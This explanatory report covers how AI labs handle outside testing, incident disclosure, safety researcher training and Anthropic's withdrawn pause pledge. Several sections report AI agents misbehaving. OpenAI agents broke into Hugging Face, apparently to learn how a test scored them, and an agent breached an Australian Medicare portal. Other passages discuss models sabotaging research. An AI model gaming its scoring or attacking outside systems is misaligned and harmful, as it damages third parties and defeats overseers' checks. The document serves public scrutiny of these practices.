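Testers of OpenAI's models sign confidentiality agreements. After release, they may repeat their tests on the public model and publish the results freely, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned before release. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what its system card includes about their work. Google DeepMind has the same control over its own summaries. The British and American institutes themselves sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

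Both companies pay some testers, and both say that payment never depends on the result. Of OpenAI's testers, only the two government institutes and METR had no financial ties to the company beyond free use of its models. Even unpaid testers need the lab's permission to test its next model.

Labs also pay members of the public to find flaws. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single method for getting GPT-5.5 to answer a set of forbidden biology questions. Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for comparable discoveries. Participants in both programs had to sign confidentiality agreements, although Anthropic let its participants say they had taken part. Google let researchers choose when to publish, as long as they warned the company first. xAI's program covered only ordinary security flaws, not the model's behavior.

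Outside testing was still happening in late 2026. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included results from outside testers. But testers still have little independence, because the lab usually decides whom to invite, what they may see, how long they have and what readers learn before the release.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of how often models make up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes.

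A competitor has the skill to find faults in a lab's models and, unlike the lab's own staff, a motive to look for them. But it may exaggerate the faults, or go easy on the lab in the hope of the same in return. Each company reduced these risks by publishing both companies' results on its tests, including those where the other's models did better.

Each lab chose its own tests and switched off some safeguards on its models to let the other test them. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product, but the findings came too late to affect the models' release.

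The exchange survived a dispute between the two companies. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests. Rivals can therefore maintain a narrow form of cooperation during a commercial dispute, at least when the cooperation reveals little that either wants to hide.

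### What labs reported before July 2026

Incident reports mostly benefit others, but labs have long found it easier to report misuse of their models than attacks by their own agents. A misuse report describes harm by an outsider whom the lab caught, but when a lab's own agent attacks someone, the lab has to explain its own failure. Between February 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI published nine reports on people who had misused its models, including state-backed hackers and propagandists. Anthropic published three such reports in 2025.

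Labs' written promises to report were weak. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said no policy required it to notify anyone outside the company if tests showed a model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious and unsolved risk to public safety. Anthropic's procedures follow the deadlines set by California and the European Union, which now require labs to report some serious incidents.

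Labs can also warn each other in private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed an agreement, through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had done so, but it didn't say which of them had shared what. The exchange may prevent harm, but outsiders can't tell how many warnings the companies have shared.

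### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

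OpenAI first brought the three investigators into its offices on July 29, about two weeks after the events they examined. A week later, it discussed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, according to one investigator's account in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR published the findings on August 26, and OpenAI wrote its own report.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done and thought. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the material.

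OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry could cover. The investigators were not to examine earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore gives an independent account of what the agents did, but it does not independently assess whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or responded well.

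OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say they disclosed in the report every cut that was important to their conclusions. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from the company.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators, and they say this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted theirs. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. But an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be tactful, even when the lab pays nothing and behaves well.

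A commenter on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law if labs would not agree. The agency doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, so it can criticize the airline without risking its access to the next crash.

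METR has also asked for more thorough inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for investigators, including whether particular training caused the misbehavior and whether the lab's planned fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Labs release new models every few months, so a lab may have replaced the model before the full inquiry ends but may still be using the training method that caused the problem.

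### The 19 cases and the Medicare breach

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, Fortune reported, most of them from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that looks harder for misconduct, or admits more of it, will have a longer list, so the number doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other labs' agents. As with system cards, critics who count only admitted failures give an advantage to labs that disclose less. California is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Other labs may take the lawsuit as a warning about the risks of disclosure, although an attack on another company would have been hard to hide.

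The Medicare case shows that a public list does little to help a victim who learns of the breach late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

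By September the Hugging Face attack had been public knowledge for weeks, but another organization still did not know that an OpenAI agent had attacked it too. A three-month delay can mean that a lab was slow to discover a breach, slow to tell anyone once it knew, or both. Better monitoring would help with the first problem, and a notification deadline with the second.

Competition is a weak explanation for not telling a victim about an incident. Privately informing the Australian government would not have revealed anything about OpenAI's products to its rivals. If the company did know, fear of embarrassment or liability is a likelier motive, and a lab with no competitors would have that motive too.

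### When silence serves the public

Withholding research sometimes protects people. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

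The case for withholding the methods is strong. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a quick software update can't fix them. Organizations have to move to newer standards based on different mathematics, and even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are hurrying, expect this to take until the first half of 2027. Attackers could use a published method long before most defenders had finished moving, and defenders don't need the method to follow the advice to move.

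Neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected, or whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how speculation grew increasingly dire without these details, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the two companies and the government tried to calm them. Naming the standards would have helped organizations decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

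Keeping the dates secret is harder to defend. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates. The dates might reveal how quickly the labs' unreleased models are improving, which would interest rivals at least as much as attackers.

Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. It had already published papers on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. According to Johnson, those findings suggest that the foundations may be weaker than experts had thought, but not weak enough to abandon the standards. The company thus published results that posed no immediate danger and withheld those that could help someone attack systems now in use, which is roughly what a company concerned for the public would do.

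The labs also had an interest of their own, as they argued in the same statement against slowing legitimate research on cryptography when some people wanted to restrict it. Because they consulted a government, which sells no AI models, commercial motives alone are less likely to have decided what stayed secret. But the statement mentions only the American government, although people everywhere rely on the same cryptography. It also gives no date for reconsidering the secrecy, and Navaie's public record of withheld research would require one.

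Either company could have won credit by publishing first, and a joint announcement removed that temptation. Any other lab could still end the secrecy by finding the same weaknesses and publishing them. The two companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States also do this research, so secrecy can allow time for the move to new standards but can't replace that move.

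## Who trains safety researchers, and who pays?

METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it was short of staff, and that shortage would be hard to fix quickly. Few people can find dangerous behavior in a new model, and training another takes months of an experienced researcher's time. Although a lab can keep a safety method secret, it can't stop a researcher it trained from joining a rival. Labs still run fellowships and let their staff mentor outsiders, and charities pay for much of the training elsewhere.

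### Skills that leave with the worker

*Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) traces the problem back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1912 that companies would train too few people because trained workers can quit and use their skills for another employer.

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) argued that trainees pay for their own general training, which makes them more productive at many companies. Learning to detect deception in language models is general training, while learning to navigate one lab's code is specific to that lab. In a fully competitive labor market, employers bid for a worker until the wage equals the value of what the worker produces. General training raises that value everywhere, so the wage rises by the same amount and the company that provided the training gets nothing back. The company will therefore train people only if they bear the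 cost. They do so through a lower wage during training, which in Becker's equation equals what they could otherwise have produced minus the full cost of the training. Trainees accept this because they keep all of the later raise.

If Becker is right, employers can't free ride on each other's training, because trainees pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages. But people will get enough training only if they can afford months of low pay and their later wages reflect the full value of their work. A safety researcher's wage leaves out the benefit to others who use the published results, so people would buy too little of this training even if they could all afford it.

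Acemoglu and Pischke pointed out that companies often do pay for general training. Most large American temporary-work agencies, for example, taught clerical and computer skills to anyone willing to learn. The agencies paid the bills, although nothing obliged the trainees to stay. The explanation is that real wages rise with skill more slowly than output does. Suppose a worker with an amount of training *τ* produces *f*(*τ*), earns *w*(*τ*) and costs *c*(*τ*) to train. The employer keeps *f*(*τ*) − *w*(*τ*), and it will pay for training up to the point where

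*c*′(*τ*) = *f*′(*τ*) − *w*′(*τ*).

An employer pays for training up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it adds to the gap between a worker's output and wage. In Becker's market, the wage always equals output, so training adds nothing to that gap and the employer pays for none of it.

Paying workers less than they produce doesn't by itself give an employer a reason to train them. If the gap is 20 at every skill level, a lab makes the same 20 on an untrained worker as on a trained one. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, found that trainees' trouble borrowing is neither necessary nor sufficient for companies to pay for training. A talented student who can't afford three unpaid months needs funding from a charity or a government, unless a lab expects to keep part of the gain from training them.

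### How bidding for staff changes the sum

Suppose training a researcher costs a lab 100 and raises the researcher's output by 60 a year (both figures are invented). The more rivals then bid up the researcher's pay, the less the lab recovers.

| Yearly rise in pay | Lab keeps each year | After two years | After four years | Time to recover 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 45 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 6 years 8 months |
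| 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 3 years 4 months |

When rivals bid harder for trained staff, people also leave sooner. If pay rises by 30 and a quarter of trained staff leave at the end of each year, the average stay is four years and the lab recovers 120 per person. If a third leave each year, the average stay falls to three years and the lab recovers 90 per person. If rivals also push the pay rise to 45, the lab recovers 45 per person.

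The training still adds 240 to output over four years, wherever the researcher works. Competition for staff changes who gets the benefit, and it can stop a lab from paying for training that is clearly worth having.

Several of the reasons that Acemoglu and Pischke give for slow-rising wages apply to labs. Changing jobs and replacing people who leave both take effort. An employer also knows better than outsiders how good its own people are. In late 2025 the mentoring program MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They trusted direct experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A lab that has supervised a fellow for four months has direct experience that its rivals lack, so it may be able to hire the best fellows for less than they are worth.

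Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow that the fellow could show other employers. This would help the whole field hire well, but it would also reduce the training lab's advantage over other employers, which is one reason for a lab to pay for training.

Knowledge of a particular company can make general skills more valuable there than elsewhere. Labs distinguish safety research from the work of building its results into a product. Engineers doing this product work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, people can't learn to do this outside the leading labs, which mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. Labs therefore have a strong incentive to pay for that training themselves. Competition is more of a threat to training in general research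 skills, such as choosing a good question and designing an experiment to answer it.

### Apprentices and young doctors

German apprenticeships show that companies will pay to teach skills that rivals can use. Apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside exam, so other employers know what they have learned. Acemoglu and Pischke use a 1991 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training, in which the average apprentice cost a company 29,573 marks a year and did work worth 11,711 marks, leaving a net cost of 17,862 marks.

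Much of that cost was the time of staff who trained apprentices alongside their ordinary work, and whom the company would have employed anyway. Excluding their time reduces the net cost to 6,340 marks. As a stricter test, Acemoglu and Pischke assumed that apprentices' work was worth twice the survey's estimate. The average company then made money on each apprentice, but companies with 500 or more employees still lost 7,575 marks a year on each one. By any of these measures, large employers were paying for general training.

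Becker's own example was the hospital intern, whose skills are useful at any other hospital. American doctors still pay for part of their training as Becker described, by earning much less than fully trained doctors during several years of residency. But senior doctors have to supervise them, and someone has to pay for that time. When insurers choose hospitals on price, a hospital that adds the cost of teaching to its bills can lose patients to one that doesn't train doctors.

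Public money eases some of this pressure. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays teaching hospitals extra for training residents. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would fund for most hospitals, and many have since exceeded their caps. That suggests residents' work is worth having even without the extra payment. It is hard to estimate how much training would disappear without Medicare's payments, because there are few unsubsidized teaching hospitals for comparison.

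No government pays AI labs for each safety researcher they train. Labs also depend less on formal training than hospitals, which can't hire doctors who have skipped residency. A lab can hire a good engineer and hope they learn the rest on the job.

### The programs and who funds them

Most organized training takes place in fellowships lasting a few months. The MATS support below is for the group starting in January 2027.

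| Program | Places | Length | Support for each fellow | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 in summer 2026 | 10 to 12 weeks | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing and meals | Charitable funders |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 since early 2025 | 4 months | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month of computing | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated in the announcement | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend and computing | OpenAI |

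MATS began as a project by full-time students at Stanford. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, it grew from 98 fellows and 57 mentors to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a year. About 2,200 people applied for the 2026 places, or about 18 for each, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for the 2026 programs. At that rate, 120 fellows cost about $4.9 million, excluding any fixed costs. About 80 percent of fellows who apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months get one. In autumn 2026, MATS offered extension fellows a monthly stipend of $7,680 and $8,000 a month for computing. A six-month extension therefore cost about $94,000, more than twice as much as the original fellowship.

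Charities pay for most of the training of safety researchers. MATS says it could not run its coming programs without donations from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The Coefficient Giving team that tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* by Asya, a member of the team. Only part of that money went to research training, as it also supported career advice, conferences, shared offices and university groups.

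University groups cost little by comparison and reach people earlier. In 2023 the same team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25 percent named a university group and 2 percent named MATS, which was then about two years old. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. It did not survey people who had tried a university group and lost interest, so the results don't measure how often the groups succeed.

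Governments contribute mainly through research grants. The UK's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since announced the first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million with new partners. A grant can pay for a doctoral student or a junior researcher, but the number of grants doesn't show how many people they train.

### Where the fellows go

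In November 2026 MATS reported that 75 percent of people who took part before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. The figure combines labs with nonprofits, universities and governments, so it can't show how much of this charity-funded training benefits the labs. According to the unsigned analysis, MATS's alumni survey, which 123 people chose to answer, also overrepresents those who did well.

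Thirty-two respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit evidently comes from showing employers who is talented, which helps every employer that might want to hire these people, including those that contributed nothing.

Safety training can also produce researchers who go on to make models more capable. An early survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, counted three former fellows working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic, working at least partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Three is a small number, but charities that pay for safety training will want to know whether it has grown with the labs' payrolls.

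Anthropic says that more than 35 percent of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety, and that it has helped many more into safety jobs elsewhere. OpenAI's fellowship started in September 2026 and ends in February 2027, so it has no results yet.

### A norm or a way to recruit?

Anthropic's fellowship probably largely pays for itself. At the stipend listed in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, four months of pay and computing cost about $125,000 per fellow. If the company hires 35 percent of fellows, it spends roughly $360,000 per hire, not counting benefits and mentors' time. It also gets the research of all the fellows, including those it doesn't hire. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attacks on a model's safeguards after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic describes this work as a key component of the protections on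 its models.

Some features of Anthropic's fellowship program go further than recruitment requires. Fellows mostly use open models and public tools, so they learn skills they can use elsewhere, and they aim to produce a paper or other public result. When Anthropic announced the pilot for 10 to 15 people, it said the field needed a broader pool of researchers. A company interested only in hiring could have given the fellows private projects on its own systems and kept the results.

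If competition weakened the practice, these features would disappear first. The published figures don't yet show that happening. Anthropic has said that over 80 percent of fellows in one early group produced papers, and now says that over 65 percent of all fellows have published their work. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes recent fellows whose papers may still be in progress, and the first may include unpublished papers.

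Some of MATS's interviewees suggested replacing three-month projects with four-week trials. Employers could then assess four or five times as many candidates, but the program would produce less research and so less public benefit. Others wanted longer programs, because three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently.

The clearest sign that recruitment is the stronger motive is that a lab would gain more from its fellowship if rivals ended theirs, because it would have its pick of the applicants. In the five-lab model, by contrast, a lab gains less from a practice as others abandon it. Competition for talent may even increase training. Acemoglu and Pischke cite work by the economist David Autor on temporary-work agencies, in which training attracts able people and more competition can lead agencies to offer more of it.

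OpenAI's fellowship may have a third motive, which is to repair the company's reputation. OpenAI (2026) described it as a pilot to support independent safety research and develop new talent. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the announcement appeared on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams preparing for far more capable AI. OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, office space and an application process within hours, so The New Yorker's report can at most explain the date of the announcement. Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which limits what they can study but makes their skills easier to use elsewhere.

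A lab can free ride on the training others provide only if it hires the researchers they trained. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A lab without such a team adds nothing to the supply of safety researchers, but it also hires few who were trained elsewhere.

### Who gives the time to mentor?

The people MATS interviewed said the field lacked senior researchers able to supervise others, and that each could take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. This shortage limits training more than money does. Many organizations therefore hire only people who need little help, which leaves training to others.

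Labs lend staff to MATS, whose mentors for the group starting in January 2027 come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran a session where dozens of researchers from competing labs and other organizations pitched projects to fellows. Fellows who take up these projects often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, so an Anthropic researcher can spend a summer training someone OpenAI then hires.

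Mentors sacrifice less than it seems. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Over 12 weeks, that adds up to at least 1,440 hours for 120 fellows, or an average of about 14 hours for each of the 100 mentors. Some give much more, but in return they get a full-time researcher, at a charity's expense, working on a project they care about.

Mentors have not withdrawn as competition between the labs has intensified. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS and 57 took part. A year later there were 100 mentors, and the number of fellows per mentor had fallen from 1.7 to 1.2. But these totals include people from outside the labs, and MATS's announcements of the two programs don't show how many mentors came from each employer or whether the labs treated mentoring as part of the job. It is therefore hard to tell whether lab employees mentor because of their lab's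 policy or out of goodwill.

Labs may be reducing another source of training by hiring academics. A professor who moves to a lab stops supervising doctoral students, and 14 hours of mentoring each summer is a poor substitute for years of supervision. Good data on these moves are lacking, and individual careers show only that people leave universities for different kinds of organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, paused a doctorate in machine learning, took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded the evaluator Apollo Research. A useful count would track professors and their students, and separate those who joined labs from those who founded or joined independent groups.

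### When AI agents do the junior work

AI agents can now do some of the research that fellows do. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study in which agents reduced ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try something, check the score and try again. Junior researchers who mainly run experiments of this kind have become easier to replace.

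Deciding which research is worth doing is harder for the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic lists among its fellows' work, tested this by asking models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. Experts also disagree with each other fairly often, so the test can't show that the models' choices would have led to worse research.

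Together the two studies suggest that labs will need fewer people to carry out experiments and more who can judge which experiments matter. MATS's interviewees similarly predicted that demand would fall for junior technical work within two to five years, and rise for people with good judgment who can direct AI systems. They had already noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because the seniors recognize badly designed code that juniors accept.

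People usually acquire that judgment by doing junior work under supervision. In the German survey, an apprentice's output covered about 40 percent of the cost of training. If an agent can do a trainee's tasks for less, the trainee's output is worth less and the net cost of training rises. Each lab would then have a stronger reason to hire experienced people trained elsewhere, while the supply of such people shrank. Cheaper experiments might offset this by letting trainees test many more ideas in a few months and learn sooner which ones fail. MATS already tests applicants to its technical track for "research taste" as well as technical skill. But no good figures exist on whether labs have started to hire fewer junior safety researchers, or on how well people learn to judge research when agents run the experiments.

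## What became of the promises to hold back?

Of the six practices, the pause pledge is the hardest to keep up by norm alone, because a lab that withholds a finished model can lose its lead over rivals, whereas a fellowship takes only money and staff time. Anthropic made the best-known pledge in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened theirs. Labs still hold some models back. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved one that had fallen short in the company's own tests.

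### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. Under the policy, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy defined the first sets of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely blank. In the version in force in 2025, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Taken literally, this promise meant that Anthropic would have to stop if it lacked those measures.

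In the post announcing the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top", and that similar policies would become an industry standard or shape new laws. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the most expensive safeguards were required.

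The first hope partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic so far. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish such a framework, but none of these rules comes close to requiring a pause.

The tests that were supposed to show when a model had become dangerous did not settle the question. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared before such studies could finish. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections as a precaution. A company has a weak case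 for asking everyone else to slow down when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous.

The pledge also allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. The pledge was therefore conditional well before 2026, although the condition was in a footnote.

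### What Anthropic still promises alone

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, presents Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
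| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and tell officials about the most worrying dangers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
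| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the findings for outside review | A strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models would not cause one themselves |

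Anthropic's own plans are mostly actions to take, while the recommendations are results a developer must be able to show. Anthropic could log all its work and publish its findings without having a good argument that its model was safe, and the new policy would still let it go ahead. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons.

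The new policy changed the starting point for future safeguards without lowering any already in place. Under the old policy, as GovAI points out, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals failed to match them. It now begins with weaker ones and adopts stricter ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The difference is largest when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, which will be most of the time, because it then keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the strict ones it would have kept under the old policy.

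Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on internal models that pose significant extra risks. If it concludes that AI like its own poses a high risk, and justifies carrying on partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its progress on them. Anthropic (2026) reported on its page of policy updates that it had met two of them by April 2026.

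### When would Anthropic still wait?

The promises to delay described earlier are in an appendix on competitors. They apply either when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every competitor at its level has contained catastrophic risk. Under the same appendix, if a rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to do so, though it would not necessarily delay a model.

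None of these promises covers a close race with one careless competitor, the situation most race models describe. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead also lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it were four months ahead, it could spend at most about four months making the model safe. Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and it admits in the appendix that it often lacks enough information to do so.

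Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause in other cases, which Anthropic called a clarification. Version 3.2 let the oversight trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which made the review process more independent. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons.

Version 3.4, effective July 8, may matter most for the pause promises. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. The July revision clarifies that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says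 the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has proved hard to define.

That is a reasonable aim, but the definition also determines when the promises to delay take effect. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it, because doubling effort may not double progress. Even the top of METR's estimated range for how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic would therefore not settle whether the definition had been met.

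The same revision reduced the number of employees who must be able to read the complete Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic promises the rest a lightly redacted version. The company had grown and some details were very sensitive. But employees are among the few people who could notice that a published report was misleading and whose disapproval would matter to the company.

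### Why Anthropic changed course

In its main argument, Anthropic treats safety as a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least careful developer. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced the choice. In Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it, so expecting rivals not to hold back is enough to make a developer stop holding back too.

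The argument is stronger for weapons, where a rival's equally capable model would undo the benefit of Anthropic's restraint, than for some other dangers. If the danger is that a lab's own agents sabotage its research or attack outsiders, every unsafe model adds to the total risk, so one lab's restraint reduces it. Even in Gan's pessimistic model, one lab's pledge reduced the risk somewhat. Any lab can also claim that it is careful and that the world is safer with it near the front.

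Holden Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite and had pushed for the change for about a year. In 2023 he had worked with METR to develop the idea behind such policies. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which gives his own views rather than the company's, adds a different reason for the change. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy was widely understood to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

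So declaring a threshold crossed would have been, in his words, "extremely damaging to the company", with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the abilities in question, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR criticized the judgment for resting mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had contained the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks after the decision, Anthropic abolished the threshold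 in version 3.0 of its safety policy. It had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised one.

Karnofsky's solution is to make a lab lose less by honestly finding that its model has crossed the line. Another would be to let outsiders decide, so that the lab's wish to avoid a pause matters much less. Version 3.0 moves only a little in that direction, since it guarantees outside review in few cases. Anthropic would also still be somewhat tempted not to declare that a model could automate AI research, because doing so would trigger its promises of delay.

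Karnofsky credits the old policy with setting an ambitious but achievable target for preventing users from tricking a model into helping with weapons. This takes work from many parts of a company, each with its own priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have built such strong protections without a public target that its leaders backed.

The record on security was more mixed. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapons-makers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. Even if that is right, a company that writes its own standard can change either the standard or its safeguards when the two don't match.

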